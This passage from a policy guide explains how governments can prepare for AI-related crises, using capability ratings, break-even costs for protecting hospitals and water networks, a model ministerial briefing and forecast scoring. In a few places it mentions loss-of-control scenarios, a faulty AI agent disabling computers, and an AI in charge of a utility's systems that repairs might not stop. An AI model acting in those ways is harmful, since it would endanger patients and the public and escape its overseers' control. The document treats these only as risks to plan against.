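A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability would help at least partly without severe side effects. A stricter rule counts only the scenarios in which the capability would change the course of the crisis. Another covers only the worst cases and counts the capabilities that have no substitute.

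So far Mengesha and colleagues have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each no more than twice. They judged that a government would usually need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so a single gap could ruin the response. Existing institutions could improvise more of the response to cyberattacks and biological threats.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But under the strict rule, mobilising institutions counted in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off an AI system already in use counted in 32 per cent, the highest share. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rankings stay this similar in a full study, a government could act before agreeing how much risk to accept. However, the similarity is less impressive than it looks, because the rules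 use the same ratings and most of them set the same minimum for effectiveness.

"No-regret" is also a generous name. The lowest rating for side effects covers capabilities that cost only money and effort, however expensive they are. Mengesha and colleagues found that every scenario fitted at least two of the UK government's five futures, and called the resulting capabilities "no-regret" under the government's own uncertainty. But Slow Burn was compatible with only 14 per cent of the library, so a minister who bought an expensive capability might well regret it if Slow Burn followed.

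They acknowledge other limits. Rating 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios means 1,820 combinations, each needing several judgements, and they stopped because they ran out of time, not scenarios. Where no government has acted before, the ratings are informed guesses. Different authors would have written different scenarios, and weighting them all equally favours whichever kind appears most often, as happened with the climate scenarios. The ratings are too coarse to use for dividing a budget, and they show what a government needs but not what it already has. The method also sets no triggers, so officials learn which capabilities they need but not when to fund them.

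Two of their suggestions are easy enough to follow without a full study. A government can name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and it can check whom officials would call at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. In the minister's case, someone should decide now who takes charge if a hospital and a water company report attacks on the same night.

### Resilience at a price

*A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* makes a similar proposal. Three researchers wrote it with the support of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé describe it on the OECD's policy blog. It recommends that officials stop relying solely on predictions of how likely and how severe a harm will be, and make society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads, and keeping the ability to adapt.

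For a hospital, the three parts could be repairing known faults, separating networks so that an intruder can't move from billing to intensive care, and buying equipment in stages. Such measures have an advantage over those aimed at one threat because they can help against several. Manual controls, for example, help whether a criminal, a hostile state or a faulty AI agent has disabled the computers.

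Almost anything can count as resilience. A spare generator, a second data centre and a third supplier would each help in some disaster, so an official who asks only "would this make us more resilient?" will never find a reason to stop spending.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, the RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life as companies connect AI agents to systems that are already complicated. He judges a national strategy by how much of AI's benefit is left after the costs of such incidents, which is a better test. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that costs more than the damage it prevents leaves the country worse off, even if it makes the country more resilient.

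The minister can apply this test by comparing break-even probabilities. The table assumes an attack would cost £10 billion and treats each measure separately. The data centre is a new, invented option.

| Measure | Cost | Share of expected loss removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual controls | £15 million | 10% | 1.5% |
| Smaller package | £60 million | 30% | 2% |
| Upgrade to full hardening | £140 million | 20% | 7% |
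| Second data centre for hospital records | £90 million | 5% | 18% |

The measures rank in the same order whatever the chance of an attack, because a higher chance raises the saving from each in proportion. The analyst therefore needs a forecast only to decide how many of them to buy. At 7.6 per cent, the second data centre is clearly not worth buying. Comparing measures against different threats, such as network repairs and a vaccine stockpile, would require a probability for each threat.

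Buying one measure can reduce the value of another. Once staff can work by hand, an attack costs £9 billion, and the upgrade breaks even at 7.8 per cent instead of 7. The analyst's forecast is now just below the break-even point, so it is worth finding out more before paying for the upgrade.

### A one-page briefing

Suppose a six-month test of AI agents on a copy of the networks would cost £5 million. The analyst puts the chance that the agents reach the trigger at 20 per cent. She would put the chance of a major attack at 22 per cent if they do and 4 per cent if they don't. The weighted average of these is her overall estimate of 7.6 per cent. As before, a six-month delay would reduce the upgrade's protective value by a tenth.

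| Plan | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Manual controls and smaller package only | £206 million |
| Manual controls and full hardening now | £203 million |
| Manual controls, smaller package and test now; upgrade only if agents reach the trigger | £244 million |

The staged plan is best, and she can now write the page.

> **Protecting hospital and water networks from AI-enabled attacks**
>
> We recommend that you approve £80 million by 31 March: £60 million for the smaller package of repairs, £15 million for manual controls and £5 million for a six-month test of whether AI agents can break into copies of the networks without expert help. We also recommend reserving £140 million for full hardening, to be decided on in October. If we do nothing, we estimate about an 8 per cent chance of a major AI-enabled attack between now and the end of 2030. Such an attack would cut off power, water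 or hospital care for 100,000 people for at least a day and cost about £10 billion, and we consider this risk high enough to justify the £80 million. Attackers have shut down hospitals before, but never with the AI systems we expect by 2030. Two colleagues put the chance of an attack at 15 and 25 per cent, and the second would buy full hardening now. We think there is a 1 in 5 chance that the agents succeed in the test. Success would raise our estimate to 22 per cent, and failure would lower it to 4 per cent. We would advise buying full hardening now if you think the agents are more than about 60 per cent likely to succeed. We would advise against the repairs if engineers find that they remove less than a tenth of the risk; we have assumed 30 per cent. After the first test, the head of the cyber agency will repeat it every three months. If agents succeed in at least 2 of 40 attempts, or break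 into a real utility's controls anywhere in the world, you will receive a recommendation on full hardening within a month. We will not spend the £140 million unless you approve it. We do not know whether criminals or hostile states would choose these targets, or how closely the copies match the real networks. The repairs may not stop an AI that a utility has already put in charge of its systems, and manual controls are our main protection against that.

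The analyst rounds 7.6 to 8 per cent because her evidence can't support the decimal. Rounding moves the figure above the upgrade's 7.8 per cent threshold, but this doesn't change her advice because the staged plan is better at either figure.

She also leaves out the earlier finding that full hardening stops being worthwhile if slow AI progress is more than 75 per cent likely. That finding was useful when the choice was between full hardening and nothing, but the minister now has better options. She describes her analytic confidence in a few sentences instead of labelling it "low" or "moderate".

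### Wording that prevents misreadings

Most of the longer phrases on the page are there because a shorter one would be easy to misread.

| Shorter wording | Likely misreading | Wording that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| "An attack is very unlikely" | We need not spend anything | "About an 8 per cent chance", followed by "high enough to justify the £80 million" |
| "An 8 per cent risk" | 8 per cent a year, or 8 per cent even after the repairs | "If we do nothing" and "between now and the end of 2030" |
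| "22 per cent if agents succeed" | The forecast is 22 per cent | "A 1 in 5 chance that the agents succeed", in the sentence before |
| "We have low confidence" | The probability is low | The past cases, the colleagues' estimates and what the test could change |
| "The test will tell us if we are safe" | A failed break-in means no danger | "If they fail, it would fall to 4 per cent" |
| "Success triggers full hardening" | The money is already committed | "We will not spend the £140 million unless you approve it" |

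The condition and the number should stay in the same sentence or neighbouring ones, because a minister's office may copy a single line into a speech. If someone copies "22 per cent" without its condition, the analyst should correct it before people treat it as the department's forecast.

### Asking the reader to say it back

The analyst can check the page by asking a colleague who has not worked on it to read it once and explain it without looking. If possible, she should then do the same with the minister. "Is that clear?" is a poor question, because Kent's colleagues had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" while disagreeing about what it meant. She could ask instead:

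- What are you deciding in March, and what are you leaving until October?
- What is the 8 per cent a chance of?
- What will you do if the agents fail the test?

If the minister answers the second question with "an attack this year", the analyst needs to move "by the end of 2030" closer to the number. If the minister says that the agents' failure would make the repairs unnecessary, the analyst can explain that the repairs are worth buying even at 4 per cent. The Joint Chiefs might have discovered by asking similar questions that President Kennedy took "a fair chance" to mean good odds.

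This checks only whether the minister has understood the advice. A minister who can repeat the page perfectly may still reject it for good reasons, such as a more urgent use for the money.

### Keeping forecasts so that someone can score them

The analyst should save each forecast with its date, exact wording, deadline and any conditions, along with the name of whoever will judge the outcome. Otherwise people will remember mainly the forecasts that came true.

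Brier scores then show how she is doing. Her overall score is the average of the squared gaps between her probabilities and the outcomes. Suppose she makes three forecasts for the coming year. She gives a 20 per cent chance that agents will reach the trigger in the first test, and they don't. She gives a 90 per cent chance that the repairs will begin by June, and they do. She gives a 30 per cent chance that attackers will shut down a hospital's computers somewhere in the country, and they do. Her score is

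[(0.2 − 0)² + (0.9 − 1)² + (0.3 − 1)²] ÷ 3 = (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.49) ÷ 3 = 0.18.

That is better than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. The hospital forecast accounts for most of her score, but one surprise doesn't show that 30 per cent was wrong. She needs dozens of forecasts before she can tell much about her calibration from the average.

The 8 per cent estimate assumes that the government does nothing, so nobody will be able to score it if the minister takes the advice. The analyst should therefore also record a forecast for the plan she recommends. Her figures imply about a 4.5 per cent chance of a major attack by the end of 2030, allowing for the repairs and, if the agents reach the trigger, the upgrade. She should likewise score the 22 or 4 per cent estimate, whichever applies, only after adjusting it for the protection the government has bought.

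Sarma and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of AI milestones that are 6 to 24 months away. They cite an experiment by Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test results between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as a set of difficult mathematics problems. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. A department that kept such scores would know whose short-range forecasts to adjust. Researchers don't yet know how much weight those scores should carry in a forecast for 2040.
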